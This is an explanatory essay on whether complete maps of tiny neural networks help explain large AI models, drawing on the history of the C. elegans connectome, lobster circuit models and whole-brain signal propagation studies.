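# Do complete maps of tiny neural networks help us understand large ones?

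## What is a complete map, and when does it count as understanding?

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps nervous systems neuron by neuron. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the internal workings of trained neural networks produce their outputs. Connectomics researchers would like to explain the human brain, and interpretability researchers would like to explain frontier models, which are the largest and most capable AI models of their time. Both are too large to study all at once, so some researchers in each field have started with the smallest system they could find. The neuroscientists chose *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm one millimetre long, and published its wiring diagram in 1986. Interpretability researchers use toy networks, which are small enough to study every part and are trained on one narrow task. Work on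 the worm began several decades earlier, so its history is a useful guide to what a full map of a small system is good for.

### The parts of a brain and the parts of a network

A neuron is a cell that collects signals through branching fibres, the dendrites, and passes them on through another fibre, the axon. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on the next, usually by releasing a chemical, though some neurons also join through direct electrical contacts called gap junctions. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The hermaphrodite worm, the sex that the 1986 map covered, has 302 neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions (Emmons, *The beginning of connectomics*, 2015). The human brain has trillions of synapses (Jain and Lichtman, *From Pixels to Minds*, 2026).

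An artificial neural network is a long calculation that borrows some of this vocabulary. Each "neuron" multiplies each number it gets from earlier neurons by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, the ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. A weight is roughly the strength of a connection. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good, and after that they stay fixed. An activation is the value a neuron takes on one input, so activations change with every input. Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, which are weights and similar adjustable numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025).

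Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Two kinds of component read these lists and add to them. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much to draw from each of the tokens before it. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time and transform the information there. Because every component only adds to the list, the numbers at any depth equal the starting numbers plus the sum of all contributions so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this additive design among the reasons transformers are suited to being analyzed in parts, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

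*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed two units for describing the parts of a network, and researchers still use both. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The network usually represents it as a direction in its activations (a particular weighted combination of neurons). A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one behaviour. In the paper's image network, for example, wheel and window features feed into a car feature.

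Many neurons respond to more than one feature. The same image network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features occurred often, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When features seldom occurred, it could store extra ones, with some interference between them. Superposition makes weights hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

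Ablation means removing a part of the network, or replacing its activity with a neutral value, to see what changes. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, as opposed to what it outputs. An explanation can easily fit the outputs without being faithful. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) recounts that image models tend to rely heavily on texture, which for an elephant is its hide. Someone who watches a model label elephants correctly might suppose that it goes by their shape, and this explanation would fit nearly every ordinary photograph.

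### What "complete" means in each field

A complete map is a record of every part and every connection. Making one for the worm took 15 years from 1969, most of it spent tracing neurons by hand through stacks of electron microscope images. The result still lacked information that a simulation needs, because a connectome shows which cells touch but not the strength of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell. Jain and Lichtman list both among the quantities that researchers must measure or infer separately.

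The complete map of an artificial network is its file of weights, which is available as soon as training ends. Researchers can also record every activation on as many inputs as they like, which the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists first among interpretability's advantages over neuroscience. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but notes that the numbers do not amount to an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording had made the same complaint more bluntly in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). A programmer can define and train an object-recognising network in under 100 lines of code, which students can learn to understand. The network's millions of weights can all be inspected, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how those weights distinguish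 a cat from a dog.

Interpretability researchers lack an exhaustive decomposition, which would divide a network's whole computation into parts and explain what each part does. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as three steps: decompose the network, form hypotheses about what the components do, and test those hypotheses. The first step is already difficult because the most obvious components, neurons and attention heads, often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore have to discover the right parts before they can say what any of them does. The worm's anatomists began with cells they could see and count, and completed their map only after long work. A file of weights is complete in the same sense, but someone who has one still has all the work of decomposition to do.

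### Four tests of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. Jain and Lichtman want neuroscientists to adopt a similarly practical standard for brains, which includes simulating a circuit's activity and predicting the effects of damage. Four tests of understanding recur in this literature: predicting behaviour on new inputs, predicting the effect of an intervention, giving a description shorter than the map, and building a working copy by hand.

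Predicting what a network will do on a new input is evidence of understanding only if the prediction comes from the explanation, because anyone who has the weights can run the network and find out without any insight. Barez and colleagues suggest asking people to predict a model's behaviour on held-out inputs, with and without the explanation, and measuring how much the explanation improves their accuracy.

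One network in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026 by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, shows what a successful map looks like. It has two neurons and ten weights. It takes two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which with only two numbers is the smaller. From the signs and rough sizes of the weights, the researchers proved that the difference between the network's two output scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to guarantee a correct answer. The other two contain the diagonal where x₀ equals x₁. There a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in a thin sliver beside the diagonal. Inputs are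 equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the predicted error rate is the sliver's share of the full circle, about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by testing the network would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The worm's map helped researchers predict the effect of an intervention. It showed a set of neurons just under the skin, with unusually large internal filaments, that looked like touch receptors. Emmons recounts that when Martin Chalfie and John Sulston killed those cells with a laser, the worm stopped responding to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. The equivalent in a neural network is ablation, which Barez and colleagues say can test whether a part is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The part is necessary if the behaviour suffers when it is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour survives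 when the part is left active and everything else is replaced with reference values. Interpretability researchers have switched off one part of a language model and found that other parts changed to take over its function, so an ablation that does no visible harm does not show that the part had no role.

Lillicrap and Kording care most about whether an explanation is short. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. The rules are useful because they are so much shorter than the list of games. Without a limit on length, a long enough catalogue would count as an explanation. ARC could check wedges one at a time in a network with ten weights, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for much deeper networks the resulting "explanation" would be far longer than the weights themselves. ARC also has a formal version of the test,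 which measures length in bits. The tic-tac-toe example is incomplete, though, because the three rules compress the game rather than a network that plays it. A network that had learned to play perfectly might be doing something else entirely, and the rules would then describe it inaccurately.

Building a copy by hand is the most demanding of the four, at least when the copy has to match the original's internal workings. The image network in *Zoom In* contains neurons that detect curves at various angles. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how earlier layers assemble these detectors, then built an artificial version from scratch. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did to synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations.

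Matching a network's behaviour, or even outperforming it, is much weaker evidence of understanding on its own. Another network in *AlgZoo* has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. After working out what a handful of its neurons do, ARC's researchers generalised the idea and built a network by hand that reaches 99%. But the handmade network uses 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to anything in it. They do not count this as a full understanding, though their method may be related to the trained network's.

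### Two steps from a small map to a large model

Whether complete maps of tiny networks help us understand frontier models depends on two questions. The first is whether a complete map of a small network leads to an understanding of that network. The second is whether that understanding carries over to a larger network, which is what "transfer" will mean from here on. The answer to both must be yes. Even a real understanding of a small network won't transfer if the large one works in some other way.

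Neither step is safe to assume. On the first, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) reports that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown. Even very small artificial networks are hard to understand. The largest *AlgZoo* network that ARC claims to understand "more-or-less" fully has 32 weights, and ARC has not yet reached that level of understanding for the 432-weight one.

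There would be reasons to doubt the second step even if we fully understood every toy network. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network with broad abilities has to store many miscellaneous facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. No short rule generates facts like these. Toy tasks usually do have a short rule, so the compact explanations found for toy networks may owe more to the tasks than to anything about neural networks in general. Lillicrap and Kording made this argument in 2019 and allow that they may be wrong, but better maps of small networks cannot remove the difference they describe between small networks and large ones. Sharkey and colleagues raise a related worry that concentrating on toy models may reward techniques that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

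ARC draws nearly the opposite practical lesson. Language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so ARC thinks a field that cannot explain a few hundred weights trained on one of these tasks is in no position to explain billions. This is a plausible case for treating small networks as a prerequisite, but showing that success on them would be enough requires separate evidence.

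## What did the worm's wiring diagram explain, and what did it leave unexplained?

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, turned to the nervous system in the early 1960s, after helping to discover how genes carry information. Emmons recounts that Brenner split the problem into two questions: how genes specify the structure of a nervous system, and how the nervous system produces behaviour. A wiring diagram would help with both. Brenner planned to collect mutant worms that behaved oddly and look for changes in their wiring, so he first needed to know the normal wiring. He chose *C. elegans* because it bred quickly, had some behaviour worth studying and had far fewer neurons than the roughly 100,000 in a fruit fly.

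### How the researchers made the diagram

Nichol Thomson, the laboratory's electron microscopist, cut worms crosswise into slices about 50 nanometres thick, or 20,000 slices to the millimetre. John White joined to trace the neurons by computer, but the room-sized machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory and never traced them well enough, so White and a technician, Eileen Southgate, did the long work of tracing them by hand.

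White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) traced the worm's wiring through about 8,000 photographic prints, as they describe in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They labelled each nerve fibre where it appeared in cross-section and followed it from print to print until they could assign it to a cell body. Then they followed each fibre through the prints again and listed its synapses. Every synapse should have appeared twice, once for each partner, so they rechecked any that appeared only once. Their most common mistake was swapping two labels while following a long, featureless bundle of fibres. Such mistakes tended to produce improbable anatomy, such as a fibre with two cell bodies or an unexpected difference between the worm's left and right sides.

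The researchers built the diagram by joining overlapping series of slices from several worms, using a male to fill a gap in the middle of the body. They sorted the neurons into 118 classes and listed the synaptic partners of each class, which they hoped would help others interpret the nervous systems of mutants. Having all the connections, they wrote, creates "an almost irresistible desire to speculate extensively on the function" of the structure, but they mostly left function to later experiments. They also warned that some chemical signals probably travel well beyond any synapse visible under a microscope, and that neighbouring fibres might affect each other electrically.

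Emmons reports that once researchers could make neurons glow in living worms, they found just one tracing error. The omissions were more serious. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, found that the published diagram lacked connection details for 58 motor neurons, which drive muscles. They used the original photographs and notebooks, along with new photographs of the old slices, to add or update more than 3,000 synaptic contacts. Their version has 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 junctions with muscle. It covers 279 neurons, leaving out the 20 in the worm's feeding organ and three that make no synapses with other neurons. They estimated that it was only about 90% complete, mainly because gap junctions are hard to see and nobody had photographed some stretches of the body closely enough.

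In 2019 Emmons's laboratory published wiring diagrams for both sexes of the worm, including the male, which has 385 neurons. The trade magazine Lab Manager reported this under the title *First Complete Wiring Diagram of an Animal's Nervous System*, although a 1986 map had already earned the description "complete".

### What the diagram explained

A worm backs away when touched gently on the head and moves forward when touched on the tail. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, explained this reflex cell by cell. White, Southgate and Brenner were among the co-authors, so the team could use the wiring data before publication. The circuit has six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons.

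The touch receptors for the front of the body, ALM and AVM, connect to an interneuron class called AVD, which belongs to a group of interneurons that drive the motor neurons for backward movement. The receptor for the rear, PLM, connects to a different interneuron, PVC, on the route to the motor neurons for forward movement. These connections explain why the worm moves away from a touch at either end.

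The wiring diagram gave the researchers a short list of cells to destroy. They could look up which interneurons lay between the touch receptors and the muscles, and predict whether each served forward or backward movement. They could then kill each one with the laser, as they had killed the touch receptors, and touch the worm again. The experiments confirmed their predictions. Chalfie said in *Scientific American*'s "The Connectome Debate" that without the diagram "we simply would not have known which cells were connected to which".

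Brenner's plan for mutants also worked, though it took longer. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-4* swim forward normally but curl up when they should reverse. White traced their wiring and found the motor neurons in their usual places, but those for backward movement on the worm's underside were receiving connections from the interneurons that command forward movement. Other researchers later found that *unc-4* makes a protein that controls the activity of other genes, and the two results appeared together in 1992. White needed the diagram of a normal worm to recognise the faulty connections.

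Results like these suggest that one well-known criticism was too strong. At a 2012 debate at Columbia University, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said that the connectome had not "materially enhanced" anyone's understanding of the worm. Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, disagreed. She told Scientific American that her group consulted the diagram for hypotheses in every experiment. By 2013 researchers had found that more than 60% of the worm's neuron types played a role in at least one behaviour. Movshon made a stronger point when he added that nobody had a comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

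The touch reflex was also an unusually easy case. The signal takes a short route from receptor to muscle, and the experimenter controls exactly when it starts. Most of the worm's other behaviours, such as finding food and avoiding harmful chemicals, depend on a dense ring of nerve fibres in the head. Emmons writes that no clear circuits were apparent there. The neurons have so many cross-connections that almost any two are linked in a few steps, so a path between two neurons is weak evidence that the worm uses it.

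Even in the touch circuit, synapse counts don't show which connections are important. The tail receptor PLM makes 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the response, and it is joined to PLM by just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. In the head, the essential link to AVD consists of two synapses out of 58. Researchers had found the same mismatch in every worm circuit they had worked out by 2013, and most early guesses about how information flowed through the diagram were wrong. The diagram narrowed the candidates, but researchers still had to kill cells to find out which ones mattered.

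### What the diagram leaves out

The diagram's most basic omission is the sign of each chemical synapse, which is whether it makes the receiving neuron more active (excitatory) or less active (inhibitory). The two kinds look the same in the worm's electron micrographs. The sign can't be inferred from the sending neuron alone, because a single worm neuron can excite one partner and inhibit another, as Karbowski (2019) points out in *Deciphering neural circuits for C. elegans behavior by computations and perturbations*. To calculate how activity might spread through their diagram, Varshney and colleagues had to make what they called a rough guess at the signs, based on which neurons expressed the genes for which transmitters.

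White and colleagues had described a circuit whose behavior depends on whether certain synapses are excitatory or inhibitory. In the head, some motor neurons receive signals on one side of the body and act on muscles on the opposite side. They also make a few synapses onto their counterparts across the body. The photographs are consistent with three possibilities for what this circuit does. If these synapses are inhibitory, whichever side becomes active first will suppress the other, and the circuit will work as a switch with two stable positions. If the neurons' response also changes over time, the circuit could alternate between sides, bending the head one way and then the other. If the synapses are excitatory, the circuit would do neither.

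That example also depends on time scales, which the diagram doesn't show. How quickly and how long a neuron responds depends on its ion channels, the membrane pores that let electrical current in and out. Most human neurons signal with brief all-or-nothing spikes that rely on sodium channels. Karbowski notes that worms have no genes for those channels. Their neurons respond in a graded way or fire broader spikes carried by calcium, and researchers have yet to characterise most of the channels involved. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) endorse the view that nobody could work out the activity of even two neurons from a wiring diagram alone.

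The wiring diagram also omits extrasynaptic signalling, in which molecules diffuse between neurons without using a synapse. Many are neuromodulators, which alter neurons' responses for seconds, minutes or even hours. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) report that the worm has over 250 known or predicted neuropeptides, one family of such molecules, and they drafted a partial map of which neurons could send and receive them. Bargmann argues in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that wiring diagrams are incomplete because modulators change which neurons take part in a working circuit.

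The sensory neuron ADL shows how much a worm's behaviour can depend on its internal state. ADL detects a pheromone, a chemical that other worms release. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions promote the opposite response and help worms gather in groups. Worms switch between the two behaviours depending on context. One control is a neuropeptide receptor, which can silence the gap-junction circuit and leave the chemical synapses working. Predicting the worm's response therefore requires knowing its internal state as well as ADL's connections and what they do.

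Researchers also assembled the diagram from several worms, so it describes a composite rather than any individual animal. Varshney and colleagues put the reproducibility of connections between worms at more than 75%, which still allows for real differences. Most researchers long assumed that these differences mattered little. Haspel and colleagues cite newer evidence that individuals vary in both their wiring and what their neurons respond to, but say scientists still disagree about how much. If the variation is large, combining data from many worms could produce an average that fits none of them.

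### One circuit with several rhythms, and many circuits with one

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in crabs and lobsters. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons, controls a crustacean's stomach by producing two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm runs continuously and squeezes the passage towards the intestine. The gastric mill rhythm comes and goes, and works a set of teeth inside the stomach. The neurons are large enough for electrodes, so researchers could map their connections and also record each cell's activity, which the worm's anatomists had no data on.

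The wiring does not divide into one circuit for each rhythm. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, and others found that some neurons switch from the pyloric rhythm to the gastric one when certain neuromodulators are present, according to Scientific American. Modulators can also silence a synapse that is visible under a microscope, or start and stop a whole rhythm. *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits*, Marder's 2012 review, calls the connectome a "minimal structure" from which the neuromodulators present at the time form the working circuits.

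Circuits with very different settings can also produce the same rhythm. In 2004 researchers at Brandeis built a simplified computer model of the pyloric circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths and chose from five or six versions of each neuron, each with different ion channel settings. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations, and about 20% produced bursts of activity in the right order. When the researchers compared the models with recordings from 99 lobsters, 452,516 models, or 2.2%, fell within the lobsters' range on all 15 measurements of the rhythm.

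Those successful models had little in common. All 150 combinations of neuron versions appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum. Only one synapse, between two of the follower neurons, nearly always had to be weak. A model can therefore match an animal's rhythm closely on every measurement and still have the wrong synapses and cells, which makes it hard to infer the numbers missing from a wiring diagram from behaviour.

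In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether real nervous systems are as variable as the models. Simulations can show that many circuits would work, but lobsters may build only a few of them. This objection bears on how precisely an animal has to tune its neurons. It does much less to support inferring a circuit from its output, because a modeller who has only the output cannot tell which of the half-million candidates the lobster uses.

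A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, used 100 versions of the pyloric model that all behaved alike. In each one, the researchers randomly changed either the strengths of the seven synapses or the 27 settings for currents inside the neurons. All 100 lost their rhythm more readily when the internal currents changed than when the synapses did. A connectome with the exact strength of every synapse would therefore still lack the numbers to which these circuits are most sensitive. Worm neurons have different channels and a different job, so the result may not apply to them directly, but worm modellers have no grounds for assuming that synapses matter more than internal currents.

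### Attempts to simulate the worm

A faithful simulation would show that researchers had filled all these gaps. According to Haspel and colleagues, it would have to calculate the output of every neuron and muscle cell from its inputs, drive a simulated body, and match the real worm under many conditions, including when an experimenter interferes with it. They wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet simulated the entire nervous system of any animal.

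Models of parts of the worm have been more productive. In 2008 Karbowski and colleagues compared a circuit model of crawling with the movements of mutant worms that had altered synapses, ion channels or muscles, and concluded that the rhythm probably started in the head. Later experiments suggested that the worm has several rhythm generators along its body, so the model was partly right.

Other modellers tried to recover the missing signs in a small network of interneurons that command movement. Using data on how worms behaved after a laser had killed particular cells, they had a computer search for the signs and strengths that best reproduced the results. Unexpectedly, the best fit made all the connections between these interneurons inhibitory. Karbowski reports that an inhibitory receptor later discovered at one of the network's outputs partly supports this, but he wants direct electrical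 measurements before anyone relies on it. The method is more likely to find the right signs than fitting to normal behaviour alone, because the results of killing each cell rule out some circuits that would otherwise fit.

Karbowski was much more pessimistic about simulating the whole nervous system. Because so many synaptic signs and ion channels were unknown, he thought a simulation would very likely behave differently from the real network, and that attempting one did not yet make sense. Many existing models used "passive" neurons, which have no ion channels except a simple leak. He allowed that these models might still reproduce a network's activity if its synapses were strong enough to outweigh the missing channels.

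OpenWorm, an open collaboration to build a virtual worm, tried to simulate the whole animal anyway. Haspel and colleagues praise its groundwork. Its contributors had fairly solid knowledge of the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, and had begun listing the ion channels in each neuron. But they knew very little about how strongly each neuron affects the others, and they could not deduce this from the worm's movements, for the same reason that a lobster's rhythm does not reveal its circuit. "Data was the limiting factor all along," Haspel and colleagues conclude. The project's design documents, in OpenWorm's *Master Reference List*, mark the 1985 touch circuit as a test for the simulation. It is a good test because the laser experiments recorded what happens when particular neurons are missing, and a model that crawls convincingly could easily get those cases wrong.

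BAAIWorm, a model published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, connects 136 detailed model neurons to a soft body in a simulated three-dimensional environment. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its builders took the pattern of connections from the wiring diagram, but the diagram didn't provide the strengths of those connections. They adjusted the strengths until the model neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings from real worms.

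BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and its ability to crawl is limited evidence that the model is accurate. Karbowski describes crawling as very robust, since most mutations have no visible effect on it and killing neurons at random rarely disturbs it. At any moment the worm's posture is close to a mixture of four basic shapes. If real worms can crawl with many faults in their nervous systems, a simulated worm can probably crawl with many errors in its model. Matching recordings of neural activity is a harder test, but it doesn't by itself show which neurons drive which, because two neurons can be active together when one drives the other or when a third drives both. To separate these cases, researchers had to stimulate neurons one at a time and record how the others responded.

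## What had to be added before the wiring diagram could predict neural activity?

Until recently nobody could both record most of the neurons in the worm's head at once and identify them. In 2021 Eviatar Yemini and colleagues introduced NeuroPAL, a strain of worm whose neurons glow in colours that help researchers tell them apart. This let scientists compare the activity of named neurons with the wiring diagram, and Yemini's team found no correlation between the two. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), some neuroscientists could not believe the result, while others saw it as an ordinary difference between hardware and software. An independent team replicated it the following year.

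In other recordings, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) did find that features of the diagram, such as its hubs (the neurons with the most connections), were strongly associated with the pattern of correlated activity across the brain. Inhibiting several hubs disrupted that pattern. But correlations in a resting worm cover only the neurons that happen to be active, and they don't show which neuron drives which.

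### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton University settled the question of direction by experiment. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) bred worms with three genetic additions: proteins that activate a neuron under purple light, an indicator that brightens when calcium rises in an active neuron, and the NeuroPAL colours. They held each worm awake but still under a microscope and, every 30 seconds, aimed a brief pulse of light at a spot the size of a single neuron while filming the rest of the head. They chose pulses that produced responses about as large as those to a natural odour. They tested 113 worms, in sessions of up to 40 minutes.

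The resulting atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately. For each pair, it gives the signal propagation, which is the measured response of one neuron when the other is stimulated, over all paths between them. Some responses confirmed earlier predictions, such as one based on gene expression that the neuron SAAD would inhibit the neuron OLL.

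Calcium levels fluctuate without any stimulation, so the team needed a strict test for a real response. A pair counted as functionally connected only if the second neuron responded consistently when compared with recordings made without stimulation. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed. Most pairs passed neither this test nor a separate one for being functionally non-connected, so the other 94% can't all be assumed to be unconnected. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

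The atlas broadly agreed with the wiring diagram. The more synaptic steps separated two neurons, the less likely they were to be functionally connected. But a large fraction of the pairs joined directly by a synapse passed the test for having no functional connection.

Comparing synapse counts directly with responses would not have been a fair test of the diagram, because a signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the connections and their strengths from the diagram, estimated the signs from gene expression, and used standard assumptions for the timing and other cell properties. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones.

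They scored the agreement with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average response for every pair. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after the researchers multiplied all its predictions by the single factor that fitted best, so it predicted the size of responses less accurately than the average did. Its predictions still contained some information, because pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones.

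An obvious possible reason for the poor predictions was that the connections had been given the wrong signs and strengths. The neuron AFD, for instance, can inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide. So the researchers fitted the signs and strengths to their own measurements, allowing only connections that are in the diagram. The predictions then matched the measurements better, but the match was still poor.

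The measured responses predicted neural activity better than anatomy did. For each functional connection, the team calculated a kernel, a curve that converts the activity of the stimulated neuron into the activity of the responding one over time. They then used the kernels to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this badly, the simulation based on anatomy did somewhat better, and the kernels did best, especially when the researchers assumed that a particular set of six neurons was driving the activity.

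A table of measured responses is a second map, and it also has gaps. It records what happens when one neuron is active, and the researchers note that only stimulating several at once would show how signals combine. The three genetic additions also slowed the worms, which crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with a normal 0.15, when given the drug that switched on the light-sensitive proteins.

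### Signals that travel outside the synapses

Some signals might bypass the wiring, which could explain why the right signs and strengths weren't enough. Neurons store neuropeptides in dense-core vesicles, packets that can release their contents away from synapses. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* lack a protein that these vesicles need to release their contents, but their ordinary synapses should still work. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 of these mutants. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected than in normal worms, and the responses matched the anatomical model better, though still poorly.

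The neuron RID shows the effect clearly. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the anatomical model predicted that stimulating it would not affect the neurons URX, ADL and AWB, but in normal worms all three responded strongly. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and depend on single-contact synapses found in only one of four mapped worms. All three neurons have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared.

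The team then searched the whole atlas for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but functionally non-connected in mutants. They found 53, which they consider candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling. One pair is the left and right AVD neurons, the interneurons in the touch circuit. These two neurons have no wired connection in three of the four mapped worms, and only one very weak gap junction in the fourth. But AVD neurons make both certain peptides and the receptors for them, so a signal that one AVD neuron sends to itself can also activate the other.

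Fifty-three is only 4% of the functional connections, but the researchers expect the true number to be higher because their search excluded pairs that signal both through synapses and outside them, as well as pairs with too few recordings. Some of the 53 might rely partly on synapses. A signal that diffuses for part of its route and crosses a synapse for the rest would also vanish in the mutants, as the researchers point out in an earlier version of the study, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022). They also had to assume that the mutation leaves the worm's wiring unchanged.

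The signals between these pairs were about as fast as the others. So neuropeptides seem to modulate neurons and also to activate some of them directly, within about a second, much as a transmitter does at a synapse. A model that includes neuropeptides only as a slow background setting would leave out this fast, direct effect.

A much fuller map of where such signals could travel was published in the same year as the atlas. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations. They kept the combinations that worked at low concentrations, which corresponded to 92 pairs of genes. They then used gene-expression data to identify which neurons make each peptide and which make its receptor.

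Mapping peptide signals also required deciding how far a peptide can diffuse. If peptides reached only neurons touching the one that released them, every neuron with a receptor should touch a neuron that makes the matching peptide. Of 23 receptors that each have a single peptide partner, 21 appeared in at least one neuron with no such contact. The peptides must therefore travel further, unless the receptors on those neurons do nothing.

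Assuming peptides travel only within a bundle of nerve fibres, 34% of all possible connections between neurons are present in the peptide network. Assuming they spread through a whole region of the body, such as the head, the figure is 44%. The synaptic network contains 2.5%. Only about 5% of the pairs that peptides could link within a bundle also share a chemical synapse. One class of neurons, CAN, has no chemical synapses and looks almost cut off in the wiring diagram, but it has strong peptide links in both directions with the rest of the nervous system.

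This map shows only which peptide signals are chemically possible. A neuron that makes a peptide may not release it at a given moment, and the peptide may adjust the target neuron without activating it. Because more than a third of all neuron pairs could be signalling to each other, the map rules out few explanations for any particular response. To find out which links are in use, researchers still have to stimulate neurons and observe how others respond.

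### Does the wiring show which neurons work together?

A wiring diagram that fails to predict individual responses might still reveal the nervous system's general organisation. Connectome researchers often sort neurons into groups by their connections and treat each group as a working unit. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) tested this practice by applying the same sorting method to the wiring of 188 head neurons and to the atlas of their responses.

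The method found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the signalling. The two groupings scored 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Forcing the method to find the same number of groups in both networks lowered the score to 0.014 or less. The clear exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed a group in both. This is unsurprising, because the pharynx has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system.

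Only one left-right pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, which help drive backward movement, also belonged to the core of highly connected neurons in both the wiring and signalling networks. The wiring runs, on balance, from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons, but Dvali and colleagues found no such overall direction in the signalling.

Some of the mismatch may come from uneven sampling. The researchers had observed some neurons far more often than others, and the neurons with more observations tended to have more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71). They concluded that this effect was too small to explain which neurons were hubs. The two networks also measure different things. The wiring diagram lists direct contacts, while the atlas combines every route between two neurons, so the groups could differ even if every signal in the worm crossed a synapse. The study is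 good evidence against reading a neuron's role directly from its place in the diagram, but the diagram could still help a model that follows signals from one neuron to the next.

### A model that needed the diagram

Leifer's laboratory built such a model, and it worked much better than the simulation in the 2023 paper. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, represented the worm's brain as a noisy linear dynamical system. In its simplest form, such a model calculates activity at each moment from activity the moment before:

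x(t + 1) = A x(t) + stimulus + noise

Here x(t) lists each neuron's activity level, and A is a table whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the direct effect of neuron j on neuron i. The researchers fixed Aᵢⱼ at zero wherever the wiring diagram has no synapse from j to i, and estimated the other entries from the stimulation recordings.

In a model like this, a signal can travel between neurons that share no synapse. After two steps, the effect of neuron j on neuron i is the sum of Aᵢₖ × Aₖⱼ over every intermediate neuron k, and longer routes contribute at later steps. Positive and negative routes can cancel, which is one way two neurons with a direct synapse might show no functional connection.

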